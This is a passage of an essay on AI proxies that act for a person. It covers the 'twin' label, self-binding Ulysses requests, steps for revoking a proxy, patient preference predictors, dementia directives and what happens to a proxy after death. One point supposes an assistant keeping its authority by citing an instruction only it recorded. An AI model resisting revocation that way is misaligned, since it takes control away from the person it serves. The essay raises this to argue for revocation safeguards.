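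Their evidence on the first reading is weaker than they suggest. They cite a study in which people saw five answers to each of ten questions, one by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and four by a language model trained on his work, and tried to pick Dennett's. They conclude that experts could reliably tell the answers apart, but the experts chose correctly only about half the time, against 20% by chance. The model was also a version of GPT-3, which is now very old. An employer who received an email from Ana's proxy would be much less likely to notice that it wasn't from her. The better objection to the label is that a convincing imitation can still be wrong about what she wants.

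They also ask which version of the person a twin should match, since people change while a trained language model stays the same. An assistant can update a profile or a memory, so its picture of the person need not stay fixed. But the copy changes only if someone collects new evidence and the update works, though the word "twin" suggests that it changes along with the person.

The model's label matters for control because it may lead people to defer to the model. If a recruiter hears that "Ana's twin" has accepted an offer, he may see no reason to check with Ana. Annoni and colleagues worry that patients' relatives will defer to such a system even when they have relevant information that it lacks. They point to experiments in which describing crime as a virus or as a predator changed the policies people supported. They don't cite a test of the word "twin", but they call for research on how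 users react to different labels. They discuss "role-playing system" and "linguistic pattern engine" as possible replacements. For a proxy, a plain description such as "software that predicts Ana's preferences, last confirmed in June, not authorised to accept offers" would be more useful than either.

### Promises to ignore a change of mind

Some people want to give up the power to revoke an instruction. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. A Ulysses contract is an agreement in which a person asks others to disregard what she will want later. Alice makes one when she tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food.

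The case for honouring such requests is that people often know their own weaknesses. The economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of those offered it, 28% accepted. After a year, average savings across everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a comparison group. An assistant that obeyed only the latest instruction could not help people keep to limits they had set for themselves.

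In psychiatry, a patient can write a directive while she is well that asks doctors to treat her later even if she objects. Someone with bipolar disorder might do this because during a manic episode she may spend her savings or refuse treatment that she would otherwise want. Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed people with bipolar disorder in the UK, and 82% of the 565 who answered the question supported such directives. Most supporters explained that illness distorts their thinking. The philosopher John Davis argues that a directive can be worth enforcing even if the patient is still competent when she refuses. He reasons that she will live with the consequences for years, so respecting her autonomy means letting her shape her life over time, as well as giving her what she wants at that moment.

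One objection is that nobody has shown why the earlier self's wishes should override the later self's. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser warned in the 1980s that these contracts could let doctors confine people who don't meet the normal legal standard for it. Under such a contract, every disagreement can also count as proof that the contract applies. If Ana had told the assistant at 30 to ignore any later wish to put family first, her considered change of mind would look exactly like the change she had warned it about. She also couldn't have known at 30 what her reasons for changing her mind would be.

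Laws that allow psychiatric self-binding directives set conditions on them. In the Netherlands, a person who is at least 16 and able to judge her own interests can draw one up with her clinician. She specifies when it applies, what compulsory care she would accept and how long that care may last. A court has to authorise the treatment. Washington State lets people decide, when they write a mental health directive, whether they can revoke it while they lack capacity. In both systems, the person can change or cancel the directive once she is well.

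That last condition separates the bipolar patient from Parfit's nobleman. She has usually been through earlier episodes, and when this one ends she can say whether she is glad the doctors followed her instructions. The nobleman's younger, socialist self may never come back to judge his document, and the middle-aged man who wants to keep his land isn't ill. The younger self is trying to govern another stage of his life, and agency law would not help him do it, because it makes authority irrevocable to protect other people, such as lenders, but not to protect an earlier self from a later one.

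A proxy should therefore honour a Ulysses request only if it concerns a temporary state that Ana has experienced before, and she has described how to recognise that state and set an end date. Even then, the assistant should usually delay rather than refuse. If Alice asks for fast food, it can remind her of her instruction and wait twenty minutes. She can still walk to the restaurant, so this is much milder than confinement. A short delay would not stop a manic spending spree, because an episode can last for weeks. A limit on large payments might therefore need the agreement of a friend or doctor she has named in advance. The assistant shouldn't diagnose her itself.

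An earlier instruction should never limit a person's power to revoke the proxy. If Ana says "stop acting for me", the assistant should stop, whatever she told it four years ago. She then has to act for herself, which is inconvenient, but an assistant that could refuse could keep its authority by citing an instruction that only it had recorded. If she wants a spending limit to remain in force after she revokes the proxy, she should set it with her bank.

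### How to revoke a proxy, and what can go wrong

1. **Ana gives the order.** She should be able to do this through any channel, without a reason, and the company shouldn't use the moment to change her mind. An impostor could also give the order, but a wrongly stopped proxy usually does less harm than one that won't stop. Stopping should therefore need only a light identity check, while restarting or deleting needs a strict one.
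2. **The company cancels the proxy's access.** It has to disable passwords, payment permissions and access keys outside the language model. Telling the model to stop is not enough, because it may lose the instruction or already have passed the task to another program. A program with its own key will carry on, so the company needs a list of every key it has issued.
3. **The assistant lists unfinished business.** Ana may have scheduled messages, open applications and offers that the other side can still accept. She decides which to withdraw. In English law, withdrawing an offer generally takes effect only when the other side learns of it, so these notices are urgent.
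4. **Everyone who relies on the proxy hears about it.** Some messages will go astray. If each of 12 recipients has a 95% chance of receiving the notice and acting on it, the chance that all 12 do is 0.95^12, or 54%. A public page where anyone can check whether the proxy still has authority would help, but only if people look at it.
5. **Ana chooses what happens to the model.** She can keep it, take a copy or have it deleted. Deletion has to include the raw records, or the company can rebuild the model from them. It should first give her a log of what the proxy did in her name, which she may need in a dispute.
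6. **Someone tests the result.** The tester asks the proxy to do something harmless and checks that it can't. The test should be repeated after the company next restores its systems from a backup, which may bring back both the model and its keys. To prevent this, the company has to keep a short note that Ana revoked the proxy, even if it deletes everything else.

Websites have a similar problem with the digital certificates that prove their identity. A browser that can't reach the list of revoked certificates will often accept the certificate anyway. In 2025, browser makers and the companies that issue certificates agreed to reduce the maximum life of a certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47, so that a bad one expires soon even if a browser misses its revocation. A proxy's access keys could expire every day and renew automatically until Ana revokes its authority, so that a copy that missed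 the revocation would stop working within 24 hours.

All six steps depend on Ana noticing that something is wrong. If she is in a trust trap, or has forgotten that she set up the proxy, she will never give the order. The proxy's authority should therefore expire after a fixed time, perhaps a year, unless she renews it after looking at what the model now holds about her.

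## Acting for someone who can no longer answer

The assistant can keep its model of Ana current only while she can answer. If she has a severe stroke, she can't confirm a change of mind, correct an entry or renew the proxy's authority, and the model stays at whatever she last told it. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies showing that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack decision-making capacity when a key decision is due.

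### Directives, surrogates and substituted judgment

An advance directive can list the treatments a person would want or refuse, name someone to decide for them, or both. A surrogate, usually a close relative, makes decisions for a person who has lost capacity. Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order for surrogates to follow. They should start with what the patient said about the treatment. If she said nothing that applies, they should work out what she would have chosen from her values and earlier choices. If they know too little to do that, they should choose whatever would benefit her most.

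Ethicists use the term "substituted judgment" for the attempt to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if she had been able to, and the moral claim that others should act on that decision. A better prediction helps answer only the factual question.

In tests with hypothetical cases, surrogates misjudged the patient's wishes about a third of the time. Most people never write an advance directive to guide their surrogates, and many directives are too vague for the decision at hand. Even a clear wish may not reach the doctor. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' medical records agreed with their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time.

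### How long treatment wishes last

A recorded wish is useful only if the patient's wish is still the same when a doctor needs it. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies of 5,711 patients. Researchers asked patients two to seven times, over periods of up to six years, about goals such as living longer, treatments such as ventilation, or where they wanted to die. More than half of the patients changed their wishes at least once in ten of the 25 studies, and in six of the 15 studies that the reviewers rated as good.

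Earlier reviews found wishes to be more stable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* summarises one from 2014, which found that most patients' wishes were stable and about 30% changed. Murali and colleagues say the reviews disagree because the earlier ones relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

But their own measure counts a patient as unstable if any one answer differs from the others, so it rises with the number of questions even if nobody's wishes change. Suppose a patient has a settled answer to a yes-or-no question but gives the opposite one 10% of the time. The chance that her *n* answers are not all the same is:

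1 − 0.9^*n* − 0.1^*n*

| Times asked | Patients who seem to change |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 52% |

That is about 7 percentage points for each extra assessment, and Murali and colleagues found the same slope in the good studies. Real drift should also produce more change in longer studies, but length of follow-up made no detectable difference. Fifteen studies are too few to rule out drift, but wavering answers could account for much of the instability.

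Some changes follow the course of an illness. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Those who felt hopeless moved towards valuing quality of life over length, and in one trial, those who misunderstood their prognosis moved towards wanting aggressive treatment. People with no clear wish at the start changed most. No study that looked at age or gender found that either made a difference, and planning conversations between surveys didn't reliably make people's wishes more stable.

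Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, looked at broader goals. They recruited 82 frail people in south London, with a median age of 84, who had recently been acutely ill. Participants rated the importance of six goals from 0 to 4, up to three times over six months. A rating counted as stable if it moved by no more than a point:

| Goal | Participants with a stable rating |
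|---|---|
| Extend life | 61% |
| Improve quality of life | 80% |
| Stay out of hospital | 81% |
| Support those close to me | 82% |
| Remain independent | 86% |
| Be comfortable | 86% |

When asked which goal mattered most, however, 82% of participants named a different one at least once. Both results can be true because most people rated several goals as 3 or 4. Those ratings had little room to rise, and a small shift was enough to change which goal came first. Ratings of extending life were spread towards both ends of the scale and had more room to move, which may explain part of the gap between 61% and the rest. The top goal alone is therefore a poor guide, so a proxy should store how much each goal matters.

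Interviews with 17 of the participants suggest why some wishes last. People kept to a wish when it matched a long-held value, when their family supported it, or when good or bad experiences of care had confirmed it. They tended to change their minds after learning something new about their health. Wishes that people have thought through seem to last best, as they did among the Dutch people with written directives.

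*Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 studies, mostly about particular treatments, and concludes that the evidence doesn't show how often to review a care plan. Until it does, the sensible times to ask again about someone's wishes are after a serious diagnosis, a hospital stay or a change in prognosis, while the person can still answer.

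### Two kinds of preference predictor

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor for patients who left no clear instructions. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about hypothetical treatments, then use the link between their answers and traits such as age, gender and religion to estimate what a particular patient would want. Doctors could use the estimate to start a discussion, or follow it unless a relative objected.

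*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where predicting a patient's preferences might help. S, a 26-year-old woman, is in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest, and a feeding tube keeps her alive. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would want. A predictor might show that most young women like her would refuse the tube. Critics object that this is a fact about other women, and that respect for S requires a decision based on her own values and reasons.

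Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised version, the P4. They would fine-tune a language model on S's emails, posts and health records, and on any answers she had given to questions about treatment. The model might then predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want the tube to stay. It would also estimate how sure she would be and how far she would want her family involved. The developers should leave out any old posts she had asked them to exclude because they no longer reflected her.

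### What researchers have built and tested

Nobody has yet published a test of the full P4. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues, comes closest, but it tests more conventional machine-learning models. The models used data on 1,811 Swiss survey participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used demographic details, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

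The result is encouraging, but it concerns one yes-or-no question. If 60% of the participants wanted resuscitation, for example, always predicting yes would already be right 60% of the time. The participants could also still speak for themselves, so the study doesn't show how accurate a prediction remains years after the last evidence of a person's wishes.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek et al., 2025) tested a language model as a proxy with 15 people in Singapore. Participants entered their goals and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and decided whether they would want resuscitation in each. They saw the proxy's recommendation only after deciding, and said it matched what they would want in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

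The agent had matched the person's own earlier choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. In nine other cases, it recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then agreed with it. Sim and colleagues suggest that its reasoning had influenced them. These participants may have learned something about their own wishes, or they may have been persuaded by a fluent argument. A patient who has lost capacity can't object to a recommendation that is persuasive but wrong.

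Nine of the 15 also changed at least one stated preference during the session. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from Singapore, describes work on a successor that learns how a person's priorities shift between situations.

### Old records and other objections

One objection to predictors is that they learn from the past, so their model of a person's values may be out of date. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* warns that records and digital traces reflect earlier circumstances and may miss changing values. It cites an Italian ethics committee's view that a recorded conversation can't automatically count as an expressed wish. S may have written at 19 that she would never want to live on machines, but thought differently at 26.

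Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that relatives also rely on old memories. A P4 could include material from the patient's last weeks, when relatives may not have seen her, while a directive may be many years old. This is a good answer to anyone who would trust relatives or an old directive instead, but it doesn't show that the P4 would give recent material more weight than old material.

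Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, points out that fine-tuning removes the date of a remark, who heard it and whether it was a joke. She argues that if S's records contain S's view, the family and doctors should read it directly. If the records don't contain it, she argues, the model will fill the gap with what people in general think, and the result will look like S's own view. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

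Her two cases leave out a third, in which many weak clues point the same way but none settles the matter. The Stanford interviews, for example, made it possible to infer many answers that they didn't contain. A model might combine such clues better than a tired relative could. But the family can check the model's prediction only if they can see the clues, so it should still come with dated quotations.

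Researchers also dispute how accurate a P4 would be. Earp and colleagues cite an earlier version of the Stanford simulations and suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than that of most surrogates. But the 85% is relative to how often participants matched their own answers when retested, which was about 80%. The raw accuracy was therefore about 68%, close to the surrogates' two-thirds, although the questions were different. Marchegiani adds that the Stanford team put the interviews in the prompt, so their results provide little evidence about fine-tuning.

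An incapacitated patient can't say whether a prediction of her choice was right. Earp and colleagues propose testing the P4 on people who can still answer hypothetical questions, including some who are close to losing capacity. They also agree with a critic that the P4 should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have refused it out of a fear of needles. That makes testing harder, because a correct prediction of her refusal would then be the wrong recommendation.

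Other critics doubt that even an accurate prediction respects the patient. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024), Starke and Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, objected that a language model can't grasp the personal reasoning behind a choice. Funer and Hempeler argue that a person who writes a directive decides something in advance, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what she might have decided. They would put more effort into helping people write directives. Earp and colleagues accept that a suitable directive is better, but point out that decades of encouraging people to write directives have had limited success. They want the P4 to be optional and people to be responsible for the decision, but a family that disagrees with its prediction may still feel they have to prove it wrong.

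If a patient has no directive and no one who knows her, even a mediocre prediction of her wishes may be better than none. When relatives are available, current evidence supports a search tool more strongly than a simulated patient.

### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

Even with a perfect predictor, it would be unclear whether doctors should follow the wishes a patient had before developing dementia when the patient now seems to want something else. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She opened a mystery novel at random places, painted much the same picture again and again, and enjoyed her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

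In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she developed once she had dementia. If she now gets pneumonia, should doctors give her antibiotics?

Dworkin thinks respect for Margo's autonomy requires following the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as the pleasure of a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. People care about their critical interests even where they will feel nothing, as when they provide for their children after their death. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. Margo can no longer do that, so on his view she can't cancel the decision she made when she could. If present contentment always took priority, nobody could protect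 herself from an ending she considered degrading. Dworkin allows that there might be other reasons to treat Margo, but he thinks treating her would still violate her autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people don't live by an overall plan, and that those who sign such documents often know little about what dementia is like. A patient who refuses treatment today can hear the risks and reconsider, but the woman who signed the document could do neither once she was ill. Research on projection bias supports Dresser here, because healthy people tend to judge a future condition by their present tastes. Dresser's strongest point is that Margo would lose a life she enjoys for the sake of interests she no longer has. Parfit's view of persons also gives the earlier woman less authority over Margo if little psychological continuity remains between them.

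The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them in 1999. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's lose a view of their life as a whole long before they lose the ability to value things, which means thinking them worthwhile and not merely wanting them. A man who insists on taking part in research because it may help others is expressing a value, and his carers should help him act on it. Dworkin's argument would then apply only once that ability has gone.

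A model built from Margo's earlier writing could correctly predict that she would have refused the antibiotics, but that wouldn't settle the dispute over whether to follow the prediction. Her pleasure in painting shouldn't change the weights in the model, because she hasn't reconsidered her values. Her carers should record it separately, as evidence of how her life is going for her now, and give both the model and this record to whoever decides.

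The case for following a directive is strongest when the person wrote it after her diagnosis, described the state she is now in, and finds the treatment frightening or painful. It is weakest when she is content and a course of pills would cure her. For Margo as Firlik described her, Dresser has the better argument, because following the directive would certainly harm her, and her earlier self could only guess at the life she was refusing.

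In 2016, a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had asked for euthanasia in writing. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her when she moved during the injection. A court acquitted the doctor, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on such a written request, under strict conditions, when a patient can no longer express their will.

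### How the law deals with old directives

In Austria, a binding directive lapses after eight years unless the patient chose a shorter period, according to the statute as reproduced on the legal website JUSLINE (*§ 7 PatVG Erneuerung*). The patient can renew it after a doctor has explained the consequences again, and any amendment restarts the period. The original 2006 law, as printed by the Austrian bioethics institute IMABE, set the limit at five years. The eight-year limit took effect in January 2019, and an information sheet from Hospiz Österreich (April 2026) confirms that it still applies.

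Other countries have chosen differently:

| Country | Does a directive lapse? | What else can end or override it |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | After eight years, unless the patient has lost the capacity to renew it | Revocation, or a major change in the relevant medicine |
| Portugal | After five years, unless the patient has lost capacity by then | Revocation, or a major change in the relevant medicine |
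| France | Not since 2016 (three years before that) | Revocation, or a doctor's finding that it is clearly inappropriate |
| Germany | No | Informal revocation, or a poor fit with the patient's present situation |
| England and Wales | No | Withdrawal while the patient has capacity, conduct clearly inconsistent with it, or circumstances she didn't foresee |

Austria's eight-year limit on directives stops running when the person loses capacity, which is when it might matter most. A woman who signs a directive at 60 and loses capacity after a stroke at 67 is still bound by it at 85, when it is 25 years old. The limit ensures only that the directive was less than eight years old when she lost capacity. Without this exception, though, people would lose their directives just when they needed them.

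Eight years is a reasonable limit for broad values. At the yearly stability estimated from the Dutch panel, people's true scores would still correlate 0.87 with their original ones after eight years. Wishes about particular treatments can change within months of a diagnosis, so a fixed expiry date can't replace a review after such events. Under a time limit, a directive also stops being binding if someone still holds their view but forgets to renew it. Austria softens this by requiring doctors to take an expired directive into account as evidence of what the patient wants.

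English courts check whether a directive still fits the person's life. In a 2003 case, a young woman had signed a refusal of blood transfusions as a Jehovah's Witness, then became engaged to a Muslim man and promised to convert to his religion. When she fell critically ill, her father told the court about the engagement, and the judge ruled that the refusal no longer stood. A test like this can catch a change at any time, but only if someone who knows about the change comes forward. A proxy with dated records could help by showing what the person did after signing.

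Laws also differ on how much capacity a patient needs to revoke a directive. In England, formal withdrawal requires capacity. Under JUSLINE's *§ 10 PatVG Unwirksamkeit*, an Austrian directive ends if the patient revokes it or shows that it should no longer apply, and the section doesn't mention capacity. A 1989 model law for US states allowed revocation whatever the patient's mental condition. Requiring capacity lets doctors override a frightened patient's plea for treatment, but without that requirement a confused patient can cancel a refusal she had considered for years. Where the directive refuses life-saving treatment, it is safer to allow revocation without capacity, because doctors can stop a treatment later but can't reverse a death.

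Agency law gives a better default for a proxy than medical law. In England, an ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who granted it loses mental capacity. Only a lasting power of attorney, which she must formally set up and register, continues. Ana's proxy should likewise stop acting when she loses capacity, unless she has expressly told it to continue certain tasks, such as paying her rent. It can still show her surrogate its model of her values, with the date of the last confirmed answer and the model's accuracy at the last audit. The surrogate's own opinions should never go into the model as if they were Ana's.

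### After death

Once Ana has died, her values can't change any further, but the model can still give wrong answers, and nobody can check them. New questions will become less like the ones it learned from, and value models predict poorly on unfamiliar subjects. Suppose a woman who opposed gay marriage died in 2000. Some people who shared her view later changed their minds, and she might have too. Keeping her old opinion in the model ignores that possibility, but updating it from other people's opinions attributes to her a change of mind she never had.

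There are three things one could do with the model:

- **Freeze it.** The model stays as it was and continues to answer new questions. This suits a narrow task that Ana approved, such as explaining her will to her family, but it will present old views as current ones.
- **Date it.** The model becomes an archive that returns her own words and when she said them. It can report that she opposed a plan in 2026, but not what she would think of another one in 2040.
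- **Retire it.** The company cancels its access and either deletes it or locks it away.

In 2025, the family of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in Arizona, played an AI-generated video at the killer's sentencing in which Pelkey's likeness forgave the man. Pelkey's sister had written the words based on what she believed he would have said, although she wasn't ready to forgive the killer herself. The video included a statement that AI had produced it, and her guess may well have been right. But the speech was substituted judgment delivered in his voice, and only the people who knew him could judge how well it matched what he would have said.

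The law gives little guidance on who decides. The EU's data protection regulation doesn't cover people who have died and leaves the matter to each country. France lets people leave instructions about their data and name someone to carry them out. Austria limits how long patients' directives are kept in its national health record system to ten years after the patient's death (JUSLINE, *§ 14b PatVG Speicherung in ELGA*). In the UK, Onwurah's proposals include an exemption for people who have died, which would leave the decision to whoever holds the data.

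While she still can, Ana should decide what will happen to her proxy. The setup process should prompt her to choose whether to have it frozen, dated or retired, for how long, and who may see it. It should also prompt her to name a person who can shut the proxy down early but can't give it new powers. The company shouldn't have that role if it earns money for as long as the proxy runs.

If she leaves no instructions, the proxy's authority should end as soon as the company learns of her death, as a human agent's does, and her executor should deal with unfinished business. The company should keep the model as a dated archive for a limited time, perhaps a year, so that her family can find practical information and anything she wrote for them. After that, the company should delete it, since relatives can keep her letters without keeping software that writes new ones.
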